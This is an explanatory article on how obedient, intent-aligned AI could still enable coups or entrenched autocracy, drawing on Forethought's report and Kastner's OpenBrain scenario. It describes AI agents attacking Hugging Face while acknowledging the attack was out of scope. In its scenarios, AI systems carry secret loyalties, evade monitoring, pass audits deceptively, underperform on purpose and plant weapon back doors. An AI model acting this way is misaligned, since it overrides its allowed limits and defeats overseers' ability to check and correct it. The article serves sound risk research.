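# Power concentration risks that would remain if AI alignment were solved

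## What solving alignment would settle, and what it would leave open

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue the goals that people choose for it. Most writing about catastrophe from advanced AI concerns the risk that this fails, and that a system more capable than its makers, with goals they never intended, might take control from humans. A smaller body of work concerns what could still go wrong if AI systems reliably did what the people in charge of them wanted. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could then have a workforce that never refuses an order. Some researchers think this could end with a few people holding power that nobody else could ever take back, or with most people losing their say without anyone intending it.

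Technical alignment, the engineering side of the problem, remains unsolved, and failures have already occurred. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", noted that its peers were doing it, and carried on. Solving alignment would prevent such incidents, because a system would do what its controller (the person or group whose instructions it follows) meant it to do. It would leave open whether the controller ought to give those instructions, which is not an engineering question.

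### Intentions and values

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, a human assistant who is trying to help H but buys apples, unaware that H prefers oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. Christiano also separated getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right, and set the second problem aside. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this property.

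This definition sets no requirements for H's character. Value alignment is the more demanding idea that a system should act on good or widely acceptable values, even when its controller wants something else.

Suppose a head of government who has just lost an election tells an AI system to draft and send orders for a recount that will never finish. An intent-aligned system and a value-aligned system would understand equally well that the leader wants to stay in office. The intent-aligned system warns that one of the orders will alert the constitutional court, suggests safer wording, asks when to send the orders, and sends them. The value-aligned system refuses, and perhaps offers to draft a lawful complaint about the count.

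Intentions and values are two of several possible alignment targets. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and finds something missing in each.

| Target | What the system does | The difficulty, according to Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literal obedience: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
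| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | People can intend harmful or unethical things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Some preferences are malicious, and deprived people learn to want less |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others |
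| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in the thief's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | Someone has to choose the values |

The row on informed preferences is discouraging because a would-be dictator who reasoned clearly and knew all the facts might still want to seize power, and an AI system serving those informed wishes would not hold back. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end. Kant and others held that reason also rules out some ends, but Gabriel points out that philosophers in this tradition agree little on which ones.

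Even the value alignment in the last row gives less protection than it seems to. A system that applied the dictator's own moral code would count as value-aligned under Gabriel's wording, which allows an individual to define the values. Value alignment is therefore a safeguard only if other people could accept the values, which is why Gabriel looks for a fair process for choosing principles instead of the one true moral theory. He also discusses the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. He has doubts about it because the training method may favour some moral theories over others. For example, reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward, fits utilitarianism more easily than a theory of rights. But to the extent that the thesis holds, engineers who solved the technical problem could load almost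 any values, and the outcome would depend on who chose them.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the same point using the economic term "principal", meaning someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A system can perform almost perfectly, and transparently, while serving one group of principals at the expense of others, so it is always fair to ask for whom it is aligned.

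Solving alignment here means solving intent alignment, although Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, count three competing meanings of "alignment", and Großmann doubts that the word has a well-defined one. The assumption is also slightly stronger than Christiano's definition. The systems must be good enough to succeed as well as try, because an assistant that tries hard and keeps failing is no use to a usurper.

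### Catastrophes and the sorting of AI risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to all or a large part of humanity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a similar threshold for "severe harm", meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts, covers unrecoverable collapse and lasting dystopia as well as extinction. Existential catastrophes differ from other catastrophes in being permanent, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likewise separates them from disasters that people can eventually reverse.

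Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and every realistic means of getting it back. An existential outcome of the last kind need not pass through any disaster. If E is an existential outcome and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe, then

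P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C),

and the final term includes a slow slide into permanent disempowerment during which nothing dramatic happens. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that nobody may drop this term without openly assuming that its probability is zero. A notion of catastrophic risk that counted only sudden disasters would miss it.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that researchers usually divide AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once, and on one much-debated reading this helped bring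 on the war, even though the railways worked as intended.

Shah and colleagues work with four headings:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might get help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving overseers persuasive answers that it has the information to recognise as wrong.
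- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented it.

Some seizures of power do not fit this scheme. If an outsider tricks the system into helping, that is misuse. But if the order comes from the head of the company that built the system, and the company's intent is whatever its head decides, then nobody has gone against the developer's intent, so the case is neither misuse nor misalignment. The system made no mistake, and the harm is not structural either, because a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say their headings are not exhaustive, so this omission does not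 contradict their scheme, but it leaves out one of the most direct forms of the danger. The 2019 definition of misuse has no such gap, because it refers to unethical use and never mentions the developer. According to Gizmodo, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed "misuse for seizing power" separately from "misuse for destruction" and "autonomy risks".

A gradual loss of influence in which nobody seizes power fits most naturally under structural risk in both schemes. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper's scope, arguing that these risks often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

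### Power and its extreme concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out "his own will despite resistance". In July 2026 Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapted this into the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over other people's resistance, and built on it a definition of extreme power concentration with three components:

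1. **Acquisition.** AI enables one actor or a small group to gain great power, which may be economic, political or military, or may consist in control over what people know and believe.
2. **Disempowerment.** The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
3. **Entrenchment.** The resulting order reinforces itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The definition is demanding because it requires all of these elements together. A company that corners the AI market has acquired power but may not have used or entrenched it. A junta that falls to an uprising after ten years acquired and used power but never entrenched it. The phrase "a majority of people" makes the definition stricter still. Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme risk as global, so on a strict reading a permanent dictatorship over one mid-sized country would not qualify, however terrible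 it was for those living there. Many scenarios that people discuss under this name start with a single country, so they meet the definition only if the new regime extends its reach or others like it appear elsewhere.

### The residual-risk argument

The claim that danger would remain after alignment was solved rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Solving alignment makes AI systems obey their controllers.
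2. Until now, holding great power has depended on the cooperation of many people, who could withhold it.
3. Obedient AI, if it is capable enough, can replace that cooperation.
4. So whoever controls such AI can escape the check that the need for cooperation imposed.

Premise 1 almost follows from the meaning of intent alignment. Premise 2 is a historical claim. Stead and Hobbs explain that heads of state have relied on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might challenge them, and that company leaders have similarly relied on boards and executives. Ordinary people have also had some power over their rulers, who needed them to work, buy goods, serve in the army and cooperate with the administration. This dependence is a weak check, and Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that many repressive regimes have governed for decades despite it. The premise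 therefore supports only the claim that dependence has limited tyranny without preventing it.

Premise 3 is a forecast, and it is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Running a state takes policing, logistics and physical force as well as paperwork. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a closely similar argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems better than humans at virtually every cognitive task, and say the worry is greatest if those systems have robot bodies. They expect human control of AGI to concentrate power to an unparalleled degree, and they doubt that any human could be trusted with that power.

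Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out an uncomfortable implication of premise 1. Nobody can build a dictatorship with a system that will not follow orders, so deliberate misuse on this scale depends on alignment having succeeded, at least to some degree. Reducing the risk of misalignment may therefore increase the risk of misuse. They treat this as a trade-off that varies with the technique and the social setting, and do not conclude that alignment research is a mistake. They argue that alignment methods which leave the risk of misuse unchanged are possible in principle, though they think many current methods plausibly increase it.

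One conclusion people draw from the argument is that alignment is not sufficient for safety. The premises are enough to support this, since they describe a route to serious harm that intent alignment leaves open. To avoid the conclusion, a critic has to reject a premise or insist that "alignment" should mean value alignment. Großmann reaches the same conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to seize power, arguing that individually aligned systems can still do damage through competition and feedback among themselves and the institutions around them.

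The other conclusion, that the remaining danger belongs among catastrophic AI risks alongside takeover by misaligned systems, needs more support. Premise 4 covers only what a controller could do, so the argument also needs a reason to think that a controller would try and would overcome rivals who have their own AI. The harm must also be large enough, and for an existential catastrophe it must be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that severe or prolonged disruption does not prove permanence and that each step of a pathway needs its own evidence. Their account measures the influence of humanity as a whole, and they say explicitly that it does not settle how that influence is distributed among people. It would therefore take a further argument to show that humanity had been disempowered if a dozen people directed the future and eight billion did not.

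Finally, to count as an AI risk, the danger has to be one that AI is responsible for in the right way. Someone could accept that obedient AI might bring a junta to power and still hold that dealing with juntas is a job for courts, parliaments and armies, and that AI is one more weapon they have to deal with. Those who count this as an AI risk reply that AI safety researchers already treat misuse by hackers and terrorists as their concern.

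## How obedient AI could help a few people seize power

The fullest account of how this might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The researchers think a single person could stage one, even in an established democracy, and they worry most about heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officials. The report describes a mechanism that would support premise 3 of the residual-risk argument, the claim that AI can replace the cooperation on which power has depended until now.

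### Why coups have needed supporters

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why in *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarised in AXRP's August 2025 podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers do not want to kill civilians or one another, and they want to be on the winning side of any struggle, so what an officer does depends mainly on what they expect other officers to do.

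Game theorists call this a coordination game, and it has more than one stable outcome. Suppose a hundred commanders each back whichever side they expect most of the others to back. If they all expect the government to survive, they obey it and it survives, even if every one of them dislikes it. A coup they all expect to succeed likewise succeeds because they go along with it, even if most of them preferred the old government. The plotters have to move the army from the first outcome to the second.

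Many familiar features of coups serve this purpose. Plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won, without exaggerating so much that nobody believes them. They occupy important buildings, which makes the announcement more credible, and it becomes more credible still when no one contradicts it. They may also call the senior commanders together and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Nobody objects, because each commander thinks it might be true.

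A coup can succeed with only a minority of the army behind it. In Davidson's example, the plotters control a tenth of the army, storm the main buildings and frighten key commanders into silence. Most of the other soldiers may still support the old government, but they don't know that their fellow soldiers do too, and anyone who tries to find out risks looking like an enemy of the new government.

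Holding on to power takes wider cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it gave way to a more democratic one. The country could not function well unless people outside the army cooperated.

Elected leaders can also seize power from inside the system, which political scientists call an executive coup or self-coup. A head of state fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and moves legal powers into the executive until no real check remains. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. A leader who does this still depends on other people and has to offer them an ideology or justification they can support. In a country like the United States, the leader would also get little help from the armed forces, whose members are loyal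 to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

### What the AI would have to be able to do

The argument is about AI systems far more capable than those available when the report came out in April 2025. These systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and hacking, and would control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers.

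The number of copies matters as much as their skill. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of such a system by 2030 if each used about as much computing power as a human brain. Copies work around the clock, so each would put in roughly five times the hours of a human employee, giving the company the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The assumption about efficiency could easily be wrong, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the company would still have the equivalent of at least five million expert workers.

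Whether AI could replace people in physical work is less certain. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match humans at every task. The parts of the argument about robot soldiers depend on that progress, unlike those about hacking, persuasion or political strategy.

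### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader rather than an institution or the law. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default. Its researchers expect pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the armed forces, where scrutiny is heaviest. They worry that this pressure could fail in ways that look reasonable at the time.

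In one of their scenarios, military officials are hurrying to buy robots to replace human soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots must obey presidential orders. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but gives them no clear guidance for when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will therefore carry out an illegal order, possibly one that brings about a coup, even though nobody in the procurement process intended to make a coup possible.

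Deciding when military AI should refuse orders is difficult partly because leaders have legitimate authority. An army needs robots that obey commanders, and a robot that refused every order of doubtful legality would be useless in a war. It is hard to say in advance how much legal risk a machine should accept, or whom it should obey in a constitutional crisis when a court and a president disagree about the law. These questions don't arise for today's military AI systems because they follow instructions and a human operator is responsible for legality. Fully autonomous weapons that were just as obedient would remove that check, because they would have no operator.

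An AI company could develop the same problem with much less publicity. In another scenario, a leading company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and tells it to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want it to have ethical constraints as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. The system will then help with harmful projects that no law yet forbids, which according to Forethought could include building hidden loyalties into the next generation of AI.

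Intent alignment makes a workforce like this useful to a usurper. Plotters have to convince others within hours that they have already won, and robots that misread orders, froze or pursued their own goals would undermine that impression. Reliable robots would also change Singh's game. A human battalion joins a coup if it expects other battalions to join, whereas a robot with singular loyalty joins because its controller told it to. The leader would not have to persuade the soldiers whom robots had replaced, and the remaining human units would know that the robots were certain to obey.

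Davidson also says in the AXRP interview that a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of a military's AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming military AI to stay out of politics would therefore be poor protection. Some systems would have to resist the coup, but most governments would be nervous about building weapons that decide for themselves when to do that.

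### Secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the company or army that uses it but works for someone else without its users and overseers knowing. Forethought considers executives of leading AI companies the most likely to create such a loyalty, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also do so.

The process would begin inside an AI company where AI systems have replaced most of the researchers and openly obey the chief executive. On the chief executive's orders, these systems would make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the chief executive. No human engineer would have to take part, so nobody would be in a position to refuse or blow the whistle. The new generation would then help design its successors and give them the same hidden loyalty. When the armed forces eventually buy AI to develop and run their weapons,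 they may inspect it carefully, but it would have inherited its loyalty from systems built years earlier, and it could work hard to pass the tests.

In 2025, AI with secret loyalties was still a distant prospect. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they get a chance to act on them, but the deception was crude and easy to find, and humans had to do a lot of technical work to produce it. Forethought expects secret loyalties to become easier to insert once AI can do its own research. Whether they would become harder to find depends on how fast detection methods improve, and on whether auditors have tools and access as good as the company's.

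Making an AI secretly loyal requires better alignment techniques than making it openly obedient. The hidden goal has to survive every round of training and pass accurately from one generation of AI to the next. It also has to stay dormant, perhaps for years, and then produce the intended behaviour. A developer that could only roughly control its systems' goals would have no reason to trust that the loyalty would work.

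### Exclusive access

AI could help a few people stage a coup if theirs is much more capable than anyone else's, even if it isn't running in an army or a ministry. Forethought expects fewer companies or government projects to have the best AI as costs rise and AI speeds up its own development. It also expects access within each project to narrow. Employees may lose access to the most dangerous capabilities for safety reasons, while the chief executive demands an unrestricted version, citing productivity, and the head of state demands one, citing national security. Once AI does the research, a project no longer needs to give its human researchers access.

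A person with this kind of access would have something like a huge private staff of hackers, lawyers, weapons designers and political strategists, none of whom would ever leak. Alignment would make their help trustworthy, whereas an adviser with its own agenda, or one that flattered its user, could lead a plotter into disaster.

The three risk factors also reinforce one another. Singular loyalty inside a company makes it easier to plant secret loyalties in the company's products. Exclusive access helps a head of state work out how to get obedient AI into the army, and helps a company leader hide secret loyalties from auditors with weaker tools. A system with a secret loyalty can create exclusive access by underperforming for everyone except its hidden master and giving the master's opponents bad advice.

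### Turning a military's AI against the state

If AI systems already do much of a military's fighting, someone can gain control of them through a flawed chain of command, a secret loyalty or hacking. With a flawed chain of command, a president or general can order them to help seize power, and the systems obey because their designers gave one person's orders too much weight. Systems with a secret loyalty obey someone outside the chain of command, and the generals cannot countermand that person's orders.

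A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could break into many weapons at once, disabling some and taking over the rest, even if none of the military's own systems were loyal to it. Forethought acknowledges that breaking into so many different systems at once sounds implausible, but argues that the weapons may share flaws. If a single company's AI designs most of them in a hurry, it may reuse software, and a few vulnerabilities could then expose the majority. Forethought recommends that militaries buy from several independent developers, which would make them much harder to hack.

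A takeover by hacking depends on the alignment of the attackers' own AI. That AI must be reliable because thousands of break-ins have to happen together, and a premature one would reveal the plot. The weapons it hacks could be perfectly aligned with the army until the moment of the attack.

None of this can happen until armed forces deploy autonomous weapons widely. They need not automate completely, since a few battalions have been enough to seize power in the past. Forethought expects military competition to overcome generals' natural caution, but its report supports this prediction more by argument than by evidence.

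### Building a private force

A would-be ruler without an automated army to subvert could try to build one. Private armies have been almost impossible to hide because building them takes many people and a long time. Forethought argues that AI could remove both obstacles, since a single project's AI might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could manufacture the weapons without human workers.

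In the report's scenario, a company automates its research and then its other work, earns trillions of dollars, and builds factories staffed by general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly, tries to break the company up. The company's chief executive orders the robots to build a swarm of tiny drones, which neutralises key officials and patrols the capital.

Secrecy is the weak point of this plan, because factories consume land, electricity and raw materials, and a company that large would attract attention long before it made a weapon. In the scenario, the company therefore builds its industrial base legally and openly, and hides only the final, quick conversion to weapons. This works only if the government waits too long to intervene and the robots never hesitate or reveal the plan. Whether a government would wait depends as much on state power as on AI.

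### Dismantling checks from elected office

In the last route, which requires no robots, an elected leader cites national security to bring the country's most advanced AI under a new government agency, and keeps the best systems for personal use. The AI writes the campaign messages that win large majorities, finds loopholes in the constitution, and chooses which opponents to prosecute under existing laws. In Forethought's version, it also carries out a cyberattack that the leader blames on a foreign country and uses as an excuse for emergency powers. Eventually the leader dissolves the legislature and meets no effective opposition.

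Leaders have turned state powers against their opponents before, but obedient AI would make this easier. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack staff. With an unlimited supply of AI officials, a leader could enforce every minor regulation against an opponent. These officials would also not delay improper orders, refuse them or leak them to the press, as some human officials do now. Replacing the staff of an electoral commission with AI that obeys the leader would be especially dangerous, since the commission exists to check the leader.

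Davidson thinks AI most directly raises the risk of executive coups, because mature democracies have so far been much better at resisting generals than their own elected leaders. Executive coups are long struggles in which each side tries to outmanoeuvre the other. Hugo Chávez, for example, spent time in prison before he ruled Venezuela. A leader whose opponents lacked comparable AI could have the advantage at every stage.

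AI could also help with a conventional military coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at the same time that the rest of the military supports the coup. This would be more effective than Singh's captured radio station because each officer hears the message privately, from a trusted source. The plan would fail if officers used different advisers and compared the answers.

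### A company head takes over quietly

Most of these scenarios end with force, but *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a takeover that hardly anyone notices. It appeared in October 2025 on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an earlier story about the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Kastner's scenario uses the same fictional company, OpenBrain, and the same timetable.

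In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to take control of the company soon. AI already does most of the company's software research, and the chief executive has a private version that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The main obstacle is the monitoring system, which the company built to catch spies and misbehaving AI. In August the chief executive pretends to be investigating spies, persuades a few compliant employees to grant extra permissions, and has parts of the monitoring switched off. Copies of the private AI then corrupt the data the company uses to align its next system, Agent-4. Agent-4 appears to follow OpenBrain's published rules, but its real goal is to serve the chief executive.

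The government soon puts a committee in charge and removes the chief executive's special access, but Agent-4 stays loyal to the chief executive. It talks ambitious committee members out of grabbing power for themselves and passes its loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5. The president merges rival AI projects into OpenBrain's. Suspicious competitors audit Agent-5 with their own, weaker AI and find nothing. By the end of 2028, Agent-5 is writing software for social media companies and helping to design weapons. It has hidden back doors in the weapons, though the back doors are never needed. An ally of the chief executive wins the presidency, and the chief executive holds the real power while Congress and the president formally remain in office.

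Kastner explicitly assumes that alignment works but checking an AI's goals remains difficult, that one company has a commanding lead, and that the person running it wants power and takes the opportunity.

One LessWrong commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that slightly biased media and minor sabotage of rivals could raise the chief executive's odds of becoming a dictator more than tenfold. If the odds began at one in a thousand, they would rise only to about one in a hundred. The commenter also doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power by adjusting what its users saw. When someone else pointed out that Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is wildly superhuman at politics, the commenter accepted that manipulation by such a system would probably work, but still doubted that weaker systems could do it. Kastner replied that even an AI no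 better than the best human politicians might succeed if it knew what everyone wanted and could influence all of them in a coordinated way. Neither Kastner nor the commenter had data on political persuasion at that scale, so how plausible a quiet takeover seems depends on how much political skill one thinks an AI can have.

### Whether a secretly loyal system counts as aligned

Agent-4 does exactly what the chief executive wants and deceives everyone else who uses it. Christiano defines alignment relative to a particular person, so Agent-4 is aligned with the chief executive and misaligned with the committee, which believes that it is in charge. LaCroix asks for whom a system is aligned. For Agent-4 the answer is clear, but most of the people involved do not know it.

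Whether secret loyalties would remain a risk after alignment was solved depends on what the solution includes. If it only lets trainers give an AI system whatever goals they choose, they could still use it to create secret loyalties. If it also lets other people check which goals a system has, an army could inspect a robot and find any secret loyalty before accepting it, which would remove the risk.

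The AI Futures Project admits that this part of its scenario is somewhat implausible. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how a developer could be sure it instilled the right ones. Unequal access partly resolves this problem. A company knows what it trained a system to do and can examine the training data, while an outside auditor may have weaker tools and see only part of the record. Unequal access does not solve the problem for Kastner's chief executive, who has no technical expertise, leaves the whole operation to an AI, and has to rely on its assurance that the new systems are loyal.

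Another comment on LessWrong argued that a system with a secret loyalty must evade monitoring to pass that loyalty on, and that this is equally hard whatever the goal. The chief executive has therefore built a powerful AI that can secretly pass any goal it likes on to its successor. The commenter also guessed, without experimental evidence, that training a system to deceive its overseers would make it misaligned in other ways. If so, secret loyalties would tend to undo the alignment they depend on. Singular loyalty avoids this problem because a system that openly obeys its leader does not need to evade monitoring.

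### How far the comparison with AI takeover holds

Secret loyalty follows almost the same path as the standard story about misaligned AI, as the table shows.

| Step | Takeover by misaligned AI | Coup through secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| A system acquires a hidden goal | Training produces a goal that the developers did not intend | An insider deliberately trains the system to serve the insider |
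| The goal spreads | The system passes its tests, helps to build its successors and enters government and the armed forces | The same |
| The system acts | It takes power for itself | It takes power for the insider |

The middle step is the same in both columns, so some precautions work against both dangers. Strict monitoring of AI research, and audits by people with full access, would make it harder for a hidden goal to spread, wherever it came from. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI serving an ambitious chief executive looks from the outside just like an AI that is using the chief executive and will later turn on them. It suggests that this uncertainty might deter some would-be usurpers.

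Misaligned goals can arise even when everyone involved is doing their best, whereas a secret loyalty needs a person who decides to create it and then does things that other people can notice, such as asking for unusual permissions. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that a government that took the danger seriously could prevent insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. Progress in alignment reduces the risk of misalignment but increases the risk of secret loyalties, which is the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

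The comparison is much weaker in cases without secret loyalty, which look more like ordinary politics with an unusually powerful tool. A president who openly commands an obedient army has no hidden goal, and an elected leader who gets brilliant legal advice from an AI may never need to deploy it.

The two dangers can also occur one after the other. Forethought argues that a coup is possible even if alignment fails, because a plotter might unknowingly use an AI that only pretended to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a time, until the AI took power from the plotter. A usurper is therefore unlikely to stay in charge without alignment. If the misalignment were obvious, it would discourage anyone from attempting a coup.

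Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, a successful coup would amount to extreme power concentration only if it also severely disempowered a majority of people and created an order that nobody could reverse. Forethought sees two ways a coup could go that far. Rapid AI progress might give one country such dominance that whoever seized power there could control the rest of the world, and the new ruler could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. A coup in a country far behind in AI would still be a disaster, but one more like past coups.

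### How likely a takeover by a few people is

The members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that the head of an AI company uses AI to become a dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. They think that including takeovers by a small group with such a person in it would raise the figure. These estimates are guesses, and they differ tenfold even among people who work together on the subject.

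*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, gives a broader estimate of about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

Heads of government are involved in most of that 23 per cent. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus attributes this low figure mainly to a government's ability to see a domestic company growing dangerously strong and stop it.

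Kastner tries to describe how a company might avoid that obstacle. In the scenario, the government takes control of OpenBrain's AI system, but the system is already secretly loyal to someone else. How seriously to take the risk of a company seizing power therefore depends largely on whether a secret loyalty could stay hidden from a government looking for it.

The 23 per cent figure also covers more than coups. It includes an autocracy overtaking its rivals, where the ruler would not have to overthrow anyone at home. The partnership between a democratic leader and an AI company is closer to the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because it combines the leader's legal authority with exclusive access to AI.

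According to nonplus, the ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can help keep a person's opinions consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence. The headline number is also easy to misread because it assumes that two conditions hold. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that both will hold should count these routes as adding about 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability, and would need a separate estimate for worlds in which alignment fails.

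The two sources estimate different things, so they don't necessarily agree just because 8 per cent lies between 2 and 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project asks about a single dictator, and its condition is also met if superintelligence never arrives. The sources also aren't independent, because Kastner's scenario draws heavily on Forethought's report, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar all gave feedback on the scenario.

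## How obedient AI could keep an autocracy in place

In an autocracy, one person or a small group governs without answering to voters or independent courts. Autocracies have ended in a few familiar ways, most of which involve people who stopped cooperating. AI that never stops cooperating would remove some of these weaknesses, but it would leave others in place and might create a new one.

### How autocracies have ended

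Some autocrats fall to coups, but the public often helps remove them. The economist Arnold Kling, in *1984 finally has arrived*, quotes a count by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated ten, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protest campaigns.

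Some regimes weaken when the ruler dies and nobody agrees on who comes next. Obedient AI could make the handover safer, because an heir named in advance would not have to win over the generals if an army of machines obeyed him or her. The heir could still govern differently, since machines that follow their current controller would also obey a reformer.

Splits within the elite would become rarer, because a ruler with AI analysts and administrators would need fewer powerful colleagues and could watch the remaining ones more closely. Splits could still happen, because somebody has to hold the authority to instruct the AI systems. If two members of the inner circle both have it, a quarrel between them could decide the regime's fate.

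Some regimes have fallen because soldiers and police officers refused to fire on a crowd. Obedient AI would make the most difference by replacing people who might refuse such orders. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who make arrests can still shirk, defect or disobey. This is a good objection to the idea that cameras and software are enough, but it would no longer hold if robots could make the arrests. Today's robots cannot do this at anything like the necessary scale.

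Revolt is harder to assess because AI affects it in several ways at once. AI certainly makes surveillance cheaper. According to Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, the Stasi, East Germany's political police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, together roughly one for every 60 of the country's 16 million inhabitants. Page points out that a state could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright similarly argue, in an article that the think tank CNAS (2020) excerpted, that nobody has to pay a program to read text messages, and that people who assume they are under surveillance change their behaviour without any physical repression.

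Russia already does this in part. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that police had used security cameras and facial recognition to help arrest hundreds of people. At first police identified people who had attended demonstrations, but after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they began to intercept protesters on their way there. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, the authorities monitor Uyghurs using biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* counts this among the forms of control that work exactly as intended.

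Prediction is less reliable than tracking. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a problem facing any system for spotting dissidents. If the system flags people on slight evidence, the regime punishes many harmless people and creates new enemies, but if it requires strong evidence, it misses real threats. Suppose 16,000 people in a country of 16 million are planning a revolt, and a system correctly flags 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 15,840 plotters and about 160,000 innocent people, so ten out of every eleven people flagged will be innocent. According to the article, China has responded to this problem with cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening. Greater capability would help up to a point, but alignment would not, because even a system fully aligned with its ruler may be unable to tell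 who is planning what.

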